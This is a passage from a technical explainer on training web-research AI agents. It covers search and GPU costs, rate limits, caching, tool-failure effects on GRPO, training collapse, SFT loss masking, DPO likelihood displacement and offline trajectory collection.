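A more recent run used much less GPU time per rollout. *RubricSearch* (2026) reports 150 updates of a nine-billion-parameter agent in under 20 hours on eight H200s. Each update used 64 questions with four rollouts per question, so the run produced 38,400 rollouts in under 160 GPU-hours, or less than 15 GPU-seconds per rollout. The figure was about 95 for DR Tulu and 75 to 113 for the pilot. RubricSearch and DR Tulu both limit an attempt to about ten steps and use models of similar size, so idle time probably explains some of the gap. However, the two projects used different models, tasks and training software, and the H200 has more memory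 than the H100.

### Rate limits

Shao and colleagues found that renting more GPUs, which usually speeds up training, didn't do so for DR Tulu because the services it called during rollouts limited the number of requests. Once a run reaches those limits, extra GPUs raise its cost without shortening it.

If a service accepts at most $R$ searches per second, a training step takes at least

$$t_{\min} = \frac{Q \times G \times n}{R}$$

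seconds, however many GPUs there are. Ai2 uses a limit of 300 requests per second to model this effect. Take a batch the size of DR Tulu's, with 256 rollouts, and suppose each makes 100 searches. The 25,600 searches take at least 85 seconds, so the model can't complete more than 42 updates an hour. Doubling the number of GPUs leaves that ceiling where it was, and doubling the number of searches per rollout halves it.

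A limit of 300 per second can't explain what happened to the original DR Tulu, though, because five million searches over 70 days average less than one per second. Short bursts may have caused some of the trouble, since hundreds of rollouts can start searching at the same moment. Another service, perhaps the free academic search engine or one of the models that graded the answers, may also have had a much lower limit. A team that wants to train faster needs to find out which service is slowing it down, because a larger search quota wouldn't help if the delay came from a grading model.

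The limit also slows training. At 70 days per run, a group that trains one model at a time can complete only five runs a year.

### What caching and asynchronous training save

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open agents with 2 to 35 billion parameters that used Serper and Jina during training. To reduce the number of paid calls, the team saved every search result and page. When an agent sends a query, the system returns the saved results for an identical query or, if there isn't one, for a query with a similar meaning. It pays for a live search only if it finds neither. It reuses a saved page only if the web address matches exactly. The same cache serves data collection, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

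If a share $h$ of searches comes from the cache, the search bill falls to $(1 - h)$ times its original size. This share could be substantial because training repeats the same questions many times. DR Tulu's training went through its questions about 14.5 times with eight rollouts each time, or about 116 attempts per question. Many of those attempts probably began with similar searches, and Shao and colleagues also cached repeated queries. Cached results also arrive faster and don't count towards rate limits.

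Caching search results by the meaning of a query is riskier than caching them by its exact text. In the honey question, the agent's first search returned general reference sites, so it added the textbook's title and publisher to its queries. A cache with a loose similarity threshold could treat the new queries as repeats and return the old results. The agent would get no benefit from a sensible change, and reinforcement learning might teach it to stop making such changes.

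Asynchronous training reduces idle time by letting parts of the process run at their own pace. In DR Tulu, a rollout pauses while it waits for a search, and the GPUs generate text for other rollouts in the meantime. The system also generates one batch of rollouts while it trains on the previous batch. ASearcher separates generation from training completely, so it can update the model without waiting for any particular slow rollout.

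In QUEST, the reward for a report or a complex answer depends on many separate checks, which together take about four minutes on average and up to 30 minutes in the worst cases. To avoid waiting for the slowest grading, Xie and colleagues send each finished rollout to a separate group of graders and update the model as soon as enough scores have come in, so a rollout that takes half an hour to grade joins a later batch.

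The drawback is that the model has changed by the time it learns from a slow rollout. The ratio $\rho$ in the GRPO objective is then no longer 1, and clipping may remove part of the training signal. DR Tulu's rollouts came from a policy only one step old, so this effect was probably small. A fully asynchronous system needs a limit on the age of the rollouts it trains on.

Long rollouts also waste GPU time if the model has to repeat its computations on the whole conversation after every tool call. *REDSearcher* (2026), a framework for training search agents, allows conversations of up to 128,000 tokens and keeps each rollout on the same inference engine so that the engine can reuse earlier computations. It also sends all tool calls through a dedicated server with fallbacks for failed searches and page requests.

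Asynchronous training makes better use of the GPUs but requires just as many paid searches. Caching reduces the number of searches as well, but the agent may train on outdated pages. A page saved on the first day of a 70-day run stays the same until the last day, even if the real page has changed.

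## Does the changing web make training unstable?

Caching stops pages from changing during a training run, which helps only if the changes do harm. Zhou and colleagues think they do, but the clearest cases of search agents collapsing in training come from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, where nothing changes. DR Tulu improved over 4,000 steps on the live web, even though its search service stopped working a few times.

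### Three problems with one name

People use "instability" for three different problems:

- Tools fail. A search times out, a service refuses requests above its rate limit, or a website blocks the agent.
- Results drift. The same query brings different results because the pages or the search engine's ranking have changed.
- Learning breaks down. The updates themselves make the model worse, which can happen with any collection of pages.

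Each problem needs a different remedy. Retrying a search can fix a timeout, but it won't bring back last week's results. Even a reliable, unchanging web won't make training stable if the instability comes from the updates to the model.

Drift is also different from randomness. The equation $o_t = \mathcal{E}(a_t)$ treats the web as a fixed function, so that the same search always brings the same results. *REDSearcher* makes this simplification explicitly and counts any variation in ranking as part of the observation. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, use a Markov decision process, in which the next state comes from a fixed probability distribution that depends on the current state and action. Search results can then be random, but the odds never change. Drift requires odds that depend on the date:

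$$o_t \sim P_\tau(\cdot \mid a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the time at which the agent makes the call. The environment is stationary if $P_\tau$ is the same at all times, and non-stationary if it changes for at least one action. An outage also makes the environment non-stationary, because an error message temporarily replaces the results.

The DR Tulu paper measured search randomness and changes over time by sending 100 queries to Google twice. On average, 7.67 of the top ten results were the same when a query was repeated almost immediately, and 6.01 were the same after about a week. About 2.3 results therefore differed when the web had hardly any time to change, compared with about 4 after a week, so more than half of the difference after a week was probably randomness. Different links may also contain the same information, since many sites may report the same fact.

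GRPO has some protection against drift because it compares attempts at the same question that run at about the same time. If a useful page disappeared last month, it is missing for all eight attempts, and the group's average falls along with the individual scores. DR Tulu's training returned to each question roughly every five days, and a search strategy that worked the first time will probably still work after that interval.

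Outdated reference answers seem more dangerous. Suppose a question asks who runs a company, and the company replaces its chief executive during training. An attempt that finds the new name now scores 0, while one that relies on an old page scores 1, so training rewards bad research. Teams can reduce this risk by choosing questions whose answers are unlikely to change.

### How a timeout turns a good search into a bad example

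Tool failures can do more damage than drift because they often affect only some rollouts in a group. In their pilot, Zhou and colleagues counted any attempt that reached ten minutes as a failure. Suppose a group of eight has four correct attempts, each of which would normally have an advantage of +1, but two of them time out. The group's mean reward falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.43. Both timed-out attempts then get an advantage of $(0 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx -0.58$, the same as a wrong answer, so the update makes two good searches less likely.

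| Rollouts | Advantage with no timeouts | Timeouts count as failures | Timeouts left out of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct attempts that finish | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Two correct attempts that time out | +1 | −0.58 | No update |
| Four wrong attempts | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Leaving the timed-out rollouts out of the group avoids punishing them, though the team still loses the computing time it spent on them.

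The effect can be worse on an easy question that all eight attempts would normally answer correctly. A group of eight correct answers doesn't change the model, but if two attempts time out, each of those two gets an advantage of −1.73, and the update pushes the model away from searches that would have worked.

Purely random failures would slow learning without misdirecting it. If a share $f$ of attempts fails whatever the agent does, a trajectory that would otherwise receive a reward of $R$ receives $(1 - f)R$ on average. Better trajectories still receive higher rewards on average, but by a smaller margin. In the table's middle case, the four correct attempts have an average advantage of +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the wrong ones.

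In practice, long attempts fail more often than short ones because each call is another chance for something to break. If each call has a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, an attempt with 10 calls has a 90% chance of avoiding such a failure, compared with 61% for 50 calls and 37% for 100. These figures are pessimistic because an agent can often retry a failed search. But long attempts are also more likely to hit a time limit. As a result, the agent may learn to stop early on the questions that most need a long search.

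### Keeping tool failures away from the agent

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe these problems from experience in *WebSailor-V2*. Their agent, a successor to Alibaba's WebSailor, can use several search sources, page readers and a Python interpreter, and it can take up to 100 steps. They report that slow, failed or inconsistent responses from outside services "contaminate the trajectories". The failures also make it hard to tell whether an agent is performing badly because of the algorithm or the tools.

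Li and colleagues put a management layer between the agent and its tools to make the tools behave the same way every time. The layer limits the rate of requests, caches results, and retries calls that time out. If a source stays unavailable, the layer switches to a backup. It also lets less important functions fail without stopping the rollout.

Retries work well when failures are independent. If 5% of calls fail, every call succeeds in only about 8% of 50-call attempts. Allowing up to three tries per call raises that to about 99%. But calls to an overloaded service tend to fail together, and retrying adds to the load, so retries work best with a limit on the request rate.

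Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in *OpenWebRL*, where they trained agents to operate live websites from screenshots. Pop-ups, redirects and bot detection can interrupt these agents as they click and type. Their system retries failed page loads and records whether a failure came from the website or the model. They also removed tasks on obscure or unreliable sites before training. Recording the cause of a failure makes it easier to diagnose, but it protects the training signal only if the training code treats website failures differently from model failures.

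WebSailor-V2 also reports a problem that good tools wouldn't have prevented. Training on all failed rollouts was much less stable and could end in what the paper calls "format collapse" after a long run. The researchers therefore left some failures out of the update, such as rollouts that reached the length limit before giving an answer.

The paper doesn't explain the collapse in detail, but one possible cause is that a long failed rollout contains many correctly formatted tool calls, all of which get a negative advantage. In the OpenResearcher data, failed rollouts average 72 tool calls and successful ones average 38. With four of each, training would lower the probability of the standard format 288 times and raise it only 152 times. Each change would be tiny because the model is already almost certain to use that format, which would explain why the problem takes so long to appear. This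 could also happen without the live web, since an agent can reach a length limit while reading stored pages.

After trying many algorithms, Li and colleagues concluded that the data and a stable environment probably matter more than the choice of algorithm. In their experiment on data, training directly on BrowseComp's test questions worked substantially worse than training on their synthetic questions, which they attribute to the small number and uneven quality of the test questions. They report no comparable experiment for the environment, such as training the same agent with and without the management layer, so their conclusion about stability rests on their engineering experience.

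Wan and colleagues offer more evidence that data quality matters. They used a language model to find faulty questions and reference answers, and discarded 62% of their original training data and 39% of a harder set. The agent improved after they both cleaned the data and selected questions of suitable difficulty. Wrong reference answers can corrupt the rewards even if the pages never change.

### Collapse on a fixed copy of Wikipedia

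In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents without a changing web. They followed the training recipe of Search-R1, whose agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and gets three passages per query. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at both three and seven billion parameters. With standard GRPO, all four models collapsed within 300 steps, and their rewards fell to zero.

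In one run, training began to go wrong well before rewards fell. While rewards rose, the model's probability of giving correct responses was flat at first, then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120. It then dropped sharply, the updates became enormous, and the model collapsed. Its first actions eventually turned into random, meaningless text.

Deng and colleagues trace the collapse to penalties on good searches in failed rollouts. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, so it penalised those searches along with the mistakes that followed. On the honey question, an agent that found the right page but made an arithmetic error would be penalised for finding the page.

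Good searches appear in both successful and failed rollouts, so they are both rewarded and penalized, but the rewards and penalties may not balance. An unlikely response changes the model's weights more than a likely one, so the penalties can outweigh the rewards when unlikely wrong responses resemble correct ones. The model then assigns lower probability to its good searches, which makes more of its responses unlikely and the next penalties larger.

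To break this cycle, the team added a penalty for making successful responses less likely. Training collapsed at about step 220 instead of step 200 with a very weak penalty, and was still stable at step 500 with a stronger one. The larger base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the best Search-R1 checkpoint before collapse.

*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a different symptom in training runs on the same Wikipedia collection. The ratio $\rho$ of a token's new probability to its old one fell towards zero. GRPO multiplies each token's update by this ratio. Suppose the old policy gave a useful search term a probability of 0.30 and the new one gives it 0.003. The ratio is 0.01, so an update that should restore the term has only 1% of its normal weight. Clipping doesn't help because, for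 tokens from successful rollouts, it limits only increases in probability.

Li, Chen and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse as an agent takes more actions, because the ratios multiply along the trajectory. This part of the argument is weaker because the standard GRPO update uses each token's ratio separately, so one small ratio doesn't shrink the updates for all the others. The experiments also allowed only five searches per question, so they can't show what happens with 50.

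Their remedy is also a penalty, which applies when a token from a successful rollout becomes less likely than it was under the old policy. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 44.2% on the seven benchmarks, and the same model averaged 44.1% with Deng and colleagues' penalty. Search-R1 averaged 33.6% in both papers. The similar results suggest that the two methods may address the same problem, although their success doesn't prove either explanation.

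*Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists other proposed causes of instability: numerical errors, rollouts unlike anything the model has seen before, and rewards that are too rare over many turns. It also warns that preventing any fall in the probability of successful responses may limit exploration, and instead proposes estimating how useful each step was. When a strong language model checked these estimates, it judged 17% of the lowest-scoring steps helpful and 83% of the highest-scoring ones. The estimates are accurate enough to spare many good searches in a failed rollout from being penalized, though the method will still misjudge some steps.

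These studies show that GRPO can collapse even when the pages don't change, but not that it usually does when training research agents. DR Tulu also used GRPO and kept improving. It started from a fine-tuned model, received partial credit for incomplete answers, and made one update per batch, any of which could have made training more stable. The contrast suggests that the training setup matters at least as much as whether the pages change.

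### Old rollouts and mismatched software

Slow websites can destabilize training indirectly by encouraging teams to train asynchronously, on rollouts from an older version of the model. Wan and colleagues tested the effect of older rollouts on the live web with a seven-billion-parameter model. They compared GRPO, which in their set-up made several updates before collecting new rollouts, with RLOO, a simpler method that always uses rollouts from the current model.

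RLOO learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher score, averaged over three runs of each method. The two methods scale rewards differently, so the team also tested a version of GRPO without its usual scaling by reward spread and response length. Removing the scaling made no clear difference, so they credit the improvement to RLOO's fresher rollouts. Training with GRPO didn't collapse, though no run lasted more than 320 steps. The team suggests that asynchronous training may have limited ASearcher's performance, but they didn't test that.

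This result may be consistent with the WebSailor-V2 team's view that the algorithm matters less than the data. The team had already made the change that helped Wan and colleagues, using only fresh rollouts and comparing each one with the average of the others, as RLOO does. It may therefore have had less to gain from further adjustments to the algorithm.

Even a fresh rollout can come from a slightly different policy than the one in training. Teams often generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and calculate the updates with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same token because they do the arithmetic differently, and these differences can add up over a long rollout. If each token's log-probability is off by a random amount of about 0.01, the total for 10,000 tokens will typically be off by about 1, which changes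 the rollout's probability by a factor of about 2.7.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that this mismatch depends on how training proceeds and how noisy the updates are, so it is more than a constant rounding error. Its remedy is to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when the average response suddenly gets longer. This kept training stable in models of several sizes.

If noisy updates contribute to the mismatch, tool failures could make it worse by corrupting the advantages. The live web would then worsen the instability without being its original cause. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested by varying the failure rate and measuring the mismatch.

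It also isn't clear which warning signs teams should watch. *Beyond Precision* recommends monitoring response length. But in Deng and colleagues' runs, length hardly changed before the collapse, while the model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply.

### Training through an outage

DR Tulu's developers accidentally tested the effect of broken tools when they ran out of Serper credits around step 1,000. Every web search returned an error until they bought more. Rewards fell, and the agent made more calls because it kept retrying. Yet the model from step 1,900 was significantly better than the one from step 1,000. Similar interruptions happened a few times during the run, and performance on most benchmarks generally kept improving.

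This is good evidence that a long training run can survive an outage. It doesn't rule out harm from broken search, because there was no parallel run with working search, and the model had time to recover after the team added credits. The agent also had other tools, including a separate search engine for academic papers, and could still earn partial credit for a report.

The outage was also an easier case for GRPO than the timeouts in the table above. GRPO compares eight attempts at the same question, and the comparison remains fair when web search fails for all of them. It becomes unfair if timeouts hit only two good attempts. A team could therefore get through a complete outage and still lose much of its training signal to occasional slow pages.

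### Could a changing web help?

WebSailor-V2 suggests that the web's variability may even be useful. The paper tracks the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is nearly certain. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, entropy often falls as a model settles into a few ways of solving them, and the model then explores less. In WebSailor-V2's training, entropy fluctuated but stayed high. The paper attributes this to the changing web, which it suggests stops the agent from settling into one routine.

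The explanation has some problems. The team built its management layer to shield training from the web's randomness, so the agent saw a less variable web than the explanation seems to require. The higher upper clipping limit in the team's version of GRPO could also have raised entropy. Deng and colleagues saw entropy rise even on a fixed collection, shortly before training collapsed, so high entropy isn't always a good sign.

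The team could test this idea in the practice environment it had also built from stored Wikipedia pages. If the changing web keeps entropy high, entropy should fall when the same agent trains on those pages, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

The evidence that drift harms training is no stronger. Zhou and colleagues say that live interaction "causes instability in non-stationary environments", but they don't report how much search results changed or how this affected training. They later describe a different problem, that GRPO sends bursts of calls that risk hitting rate limits or overloading services, but they don't report how often this happened. Their pilot was probably too short to reveal a slow breakdown in learning, since it lasted only 50 steps and the decline in Deng and colleagues' run began at about step 60.

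Tool failures also affect offline training, because they can occur while a team collects trajectories. Zhou and colleagues discard any trajectory in which a tool returned an error or nothing. A team training online could filter its rollouts the same way, but it would have to generate replacements during training.

Researchers could test the effects separately using a stored copy of the web. They could train the same model on the same questions several times, adding timeouts at a known rate in one run and replacing the pages with a later copy halfway through another. If only the timeouts disrupted training, a team would benefit more from reliable tools than from an unchanging web.

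## How is an agent trained from fixed trajectories?

Offline training can't start without good trajectories. Producing them requires difficult questions, a model that can answer those questions, and a way to tell a good search from a poor one. OffSeeker had to build all three itself.

### Making the questions

Zhou and colleagues generated their questions with a program called DeepForge. ASearcher and DeepDive had built theirs from stored copies of Wikipedia, which take work to prepare and cover only a small part of the web. DeepForge needs only a language model and a search service:

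1. The model lists varied nouns in Chinese or English, such as brands, films, plants and organisations.
2. The program searches the web for each noun, and the model picks out further names from the pages, preferring obscure ones.
3. Starting from each name, a search agent collects facts about it and its links to other names, then explores some of those in turn. This produces a graph. In the developers' own illustration, one link runs from the web server Nginx to its creator, Igor Sysoev.
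4. DeepSeek-V3.1 writes a question whose answer is a name in the graph. Its instructions ask for vague clues, such as "a short-lived show", instead of exact dates or numbers.
5. A last step removes any clues that still give too much away.

One of the resulting questions leads from a material in a Zelda video game to an achievement in another game, Honkai: Star Rail, then to a recipe called "Sword in the Stone". The question doesn't name either game. Zhou and colleagues note that Wikipedia's articles on the games lack the details needed to write such a question.

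DeepForge produced 66,000 questions. On a sample of 5,000, DeepSeek-V3.1 needed an average of 11.2 tool calls per question, compared with 10.6 for WebExplorer's questions and 6.5 for ASearcher's. By this measure, the questions are about as hard as WebExplorer's. But the number of calls is only a rough guide to difficulty, because an ambiguous question can also take many calls to answer. Removing clues makes ambiguity more likely, and the paper doesn't report how many of the final questions have only one correct answer.

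### Turning attempts into examples

Proprietary models then attempted the questions on the live web. The team added a few examples from existing datasets so that the agent would keep other skills, such as running code. Each trajectory went through five checks, and the team discarded it as soon as it failed one:

- No tool call returned an error or an empty result.
- The reasoning and tool calls followed the required format.
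- The trajectory was between 8,192 and 131,072 tokens long. Shorter ones usually came from easy questions.
- A judge model accepted the final answer.
- A language model read the whole trajectory and found no serious faults, such as invented search results, faulty logic or a mistaken assumption that the agent kept despite contrary evidence.

About 33,000 trajectories remained. Only the last check could catch flaws like the wrong website and the misstated weight in the honey example. Zhou and colleagues don't report how reliably the model detects such flaws.

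The answer check may matter less than it seems. OpenResearcher fine-tuned the same model separately on correct trajectories, incorrect ones and a mixture. The three versions scored 54.8%, 55.1% and 54.5% on BrowseComp-Plus, which is no real difference. A strong model's failed search probably still contains many sensible steps for a student to copy. Other filtering may still matter, because OpenResearcher had already removed unfinished trajectories and those with malformed tool calls.

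### Which tokens should count?

The trajectories also contain text that the tools returned. GRPO leaves this text out of its updates, but SFT can include it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, use a version of the loss that makes the choice explicit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i}) + \lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal{O}}\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{|\mathcal{A}|+\lambda|\mathcal{O}|}$$

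$y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the tokens the agent wrote (its thoughts, tool calls and final answer), and $\mathcal{O}$ contains the tokens the tools returned. A token that the model gives a probability of 0.30 adds 1.20 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.90 adds 0.11. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the tool output counts. Setting it to 0 masks the output, as in GRPO, and setting it to 1 treats all tokens alike.

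The choice matters a lot for search agents. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) found that more than 85% of the text agents had accumulated by the end of their searches on BrowseComp-Plus came from tools. With $\lambda = 1$, most of the training would therefore go into predicting web pages. The usual rule, set out in the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), is to train only on tokens the model generated.

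Some experimental evidence supports this rule. In *Youtu-LLM*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2025) added deep-research trajectories to the training of a small model and tested its planning, tool use and basic skills. The average score was 26.2% without the trajectories, 27.5% with them unmasked, and 29.6% with the tool output, system prompt and user's question masked. On some of the team's coding trajectories, masking made little difference.

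Zhang and colleagues argue against masking the loss on tool output when reinforcement learning will follow. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 trajectories of agents working at a command line, with and without masking. The two versions performed about equally well after SFT, but not after GRPO. With four billion parameters, the unmasked version solved 7.2% of tasks in one attempt and the masked version 5.6%. With eight billion, the unmasked version solved slightly fewer tasks in one attempt (11.0% versus 12.3%) but more in sixteen attempts (27.0% versus 23.6%).

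These results may not carry over to web research. A command largely determines its output, so predicting the output teaches the model what the command does. A search query determines much less about the text of the pages it finds.

The SFT formula in the OffSeeker paper sums over every token, including tool output, and the paper doesn't mention a mask. The formula may be shorthand, since fine-tuning software often masks tool output by default, but anyone repeating the work should check the code.

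### Learning from better and worse attempts

For the preference stage, OffSeeker's SFT version attempted each question several times, and a strong language model scored the attempts on their logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Zhou and colleagues took the two best and two worst attempts at each question and paired each good one with each bad one, which gives up to four pairs. They kept only the pairs in which the good attempt scored higher, which left about 21,000. On the honey question, a pair might consist of a better attempt that found the textbook's densities and a worse one that used figures from a general reference site.

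DPO trains on these pairs directly. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and its derivation begins with a goal from reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\pi}\big[r(q,T)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(q,T)$ is the reward for trajectory $T$ on question $q$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, in this case the SFT version of OffSeeker. The second term is the same penalty that DeepResearcher used, and $\beta$ sets its size. The best policy for this goal is

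$$\pi^*(T\mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid q)\,\exp\!\big(r(q,T)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of trajectories with high rewards. $Z(q)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing over every possible trajectory, which is impractical, but it drops out later. Solving for the reward gives

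$$r(q,T) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(T\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid q)} + \beta\log Z(q)$$

The next step assumes that a judge prefers trajectory $T^+$ to $T^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(q,T^+) - r(q,T^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both trajectories answer the same question, so the $Z(q)$ terms cancel. The method then replaces the unknown best policy with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts that model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

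$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_\theta(T^+) - \Delta_\theta(T^-)\big)\Big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(T) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(T\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(T\mid q)}$$

The log-ratio $\Delta_\theta(T)$ is positive if training has made a trajectory more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Only the agent's own tokens affect it, because the tools behave the same way under both models. (The derivation also assumes that the policy alone determines the whole trajectory. That is exact if the same action always brings the same result, but only approximate on the live web.)

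Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has moved the log-ratio to +2 for the better trajectory and −3 for the worse one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$.

| | Better trajectory's log-ratio | Worse trajectory's log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Better rises, worse falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
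| Both fall | −5 | −10 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the middle row, the better trajectory has become about seven times more likely. In the last row, it has become about 150 times less likely, but the loss is the same because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the better and worse trajectories.

### When good trajectories become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other responses. This is harmless if they are equally good, such as the same search in slightly different words, but they can be much worse. When the team trained models to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, they used preference training to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often, but its refusal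 rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. Lowering the probability of the worse response then lowers that of the better one too. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on prompts outside the training data.

Search agents seem prone to this problem because two attempts by the same model at the same question are often similar. An identical opening does no harm, since its contribution to the loss cancels exactly. The problem could start once the attempts diverge but still use similar searches and reasoning. The lost probability might then go to malformed tool calls or invented results. Deng and colleagues blamed the collapse of GRPO on a related effect, in which penalties on failed rollouts lowered the probability of good searches.

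Log-ratios for long trajectories require careful interpretation. If the agent wrote 5,000 tokens, a log-ratio of −5 means that each token became only about 0.1% less likely on average. The total drop could be harmless if it is spread evenly across the tokens, or serious if it is concentrated in a few important choices.

Zhou and colleagues plot the DPO margin during training but not the probability of the better trajectories, so their curves can't show whether displacement occurred. The DPO version scored higher than the SFT version on all six of their benchmarks, which makes severe damage unlikely. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss can guard against displacement by also training the model to reproduce the better trajectory. In Razin and colleagues' experiments on refusals, removing the pairs whose two responses were most similar worked better than adding an SFT term.

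Long trajectories are another problem. OffSeeker's SFT stage used sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, but its DPO stage was limited to 48,000, probably because each comparison involves two trajectories, which takes more memory. The paper doesn't specify whether longer trajectories were shortened or left out. Shortening a trajectory can remove its final answer, which may be what made it better or worse than the other. Leaving out the long trajectories means the model gets no preference training on the longest searches.

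The length of the DPO stage is also unclear. The paper reports a single pass through 21,000 pairs in batches of 512, which takes about 41 updates. But it also says that the final model comes from step 200, which would be nearly five passes. The difference matters for reproducing the result because extra passes give displacement more time to build up.

### Comparing single actions

Even without displacement, DPO on whole trajectories assigns credit as crudely as GRPO does, because it penalises the good steps in the worse trajectory along with the mistakes. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids this by comparing one action at a time.

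One method goes through an expert's trajectory step by step. At each step, the model in training reads the expert's history up to that point and proposes four possible next actions. The method discards invalid proposals and those equivalent to the expert's action, then treats the most likely remaining proposal as the worse action and the expert's action as the better one. The model keeps producing new proposals as it learns, but this is still offline training because the method never runs a tool.

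Chen and Yuille fine-tune the model first and keep an SFT term in the loss to prevent displacement. They also present the same decisions in several formats so the model learns which action to choose, not just how to write it. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, their two-billion-parameter model scored 90.9% with the SFT term and 72.5% without it.

On τ-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of a shop, a nine-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of the tasks after SFT, 41.4% after Agentic-DPO and 40.0% after GRPO. A method that applies DPO to whole trajectories averaged 20.9%, and its results varied widely between runs. Compared with an SFT update, an Agentic-DPO update took 1.6 times as long and a GRPO update took 13.6 times as long.

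Chen and Yuille didn't test their method on web research, where it may work less well. In a shop, there is often one correct way to look up an order, but a researcher can phrase a search in many ways. The method treats two tool calls as equivalent only if they use the same tool and, after minor tidying, the same arguments. If the expert searched for "density of honey at 25C" and the model proposed "honey density 25 °C", the method would treat the model's query as a mistake. Training on such a pair teaches the model nothing useful, and may also make displacement more likely because the two queries are so similar.

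The method also trains only on situations found in expert trajectories. Chen and Yuille add artificial mistakes to some histories so the model can practise recovering, but these mistakes may not resemble the problems it encounters during a long search. They acknowledge that tasks needing much exploration beyond the expert's examples may still benefit from online training.

### Collecting trajectories on a stored web

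For OpenResearcher, Li and colleagues took about 6,000 questions from an existing dataset and used the live web only once for each, to find pages that supported the known answer. They searched for the question and answer together, which makes the evidence much easier to find. They mixed the resulting 10,000 or so "gold" documents with 15 million ordinary pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and built a local search engine for the combined set.

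GPT-OSS-120B then attempted each question 16 times without seeing the answer. The team kept 97,000 trajectories and fine-tuned a smaller model on the roughly 55,000 that reached the correct answer. Fine-tuning took about eight hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 64 GPU-hours. The team did no preference training.

The gold documents were essential. When the team left them out and generated new trajectories, the teacher's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 43.8%. The student's score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 54.8% to 6.4%, below the 20.8% of the Nemotron model used for comparison. The teacher may have answered many questions from memory when it couldn't find the evidence. The student would then have learned to answer without evidence too, which works less well for a smaller model because it stores fewer facts.

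Running the teacher took 64 H100s about two days, or roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 48 times as much as the fine-tuning used. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an H100, running the teacher cost about $6,100.

Using the stored web instead of Serper saved an estimated $2,900, before counting the cost of building the collection. Li and colleagues put the saving at $5,760, because they assume 5.76 million searches and treat their own search engine as free. But 97,000 trajectories with the reported average of 33.6 searches each make only about 3.3 million searches, which would cost $3,300 through Serper. The local search engine ran on four H100s, which would cost about $380 for two days.

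### What "zero API cost" leaves out

Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's API cost as zero, which is correct for the training itself but leaves out the searches that produced the data. The paper doesn't report the cost of those searches, so the following is a rough estimate based on its other figures.

If the 33,000 SFT trajectories averaged 11.2 tool calls, the figure measured on the question sample, they contain about 370,000 calls. The 21,000 preference pairs came from at least 5,250 questions, since each question yielded at most four pairs. With at least four attempts per question, that is at least 21,000 attempts and, at 11.2 calls each, at least 235,000 more calls.

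| | Calls | Cost at $1 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT trajectories that passed the checks (estimate) | 370,000 | $370 |
| Attempts behind the preference pairs (estimate) | 235,000 or more | $235 or more |
| The 50-step GRPO pilot (reported cost) | 350,000 | $350 |

The estimates could be too high, because some tool calls open pages or run code instead of making paid searches. They could be too low, because the agent can send several queries in one call (it sent four in the honey example) and the service may charge for each. They also leave out discarded attempts and the searches DeepForge made while writing 66,000 questions. If each question took just five searches, those searches would add $330.

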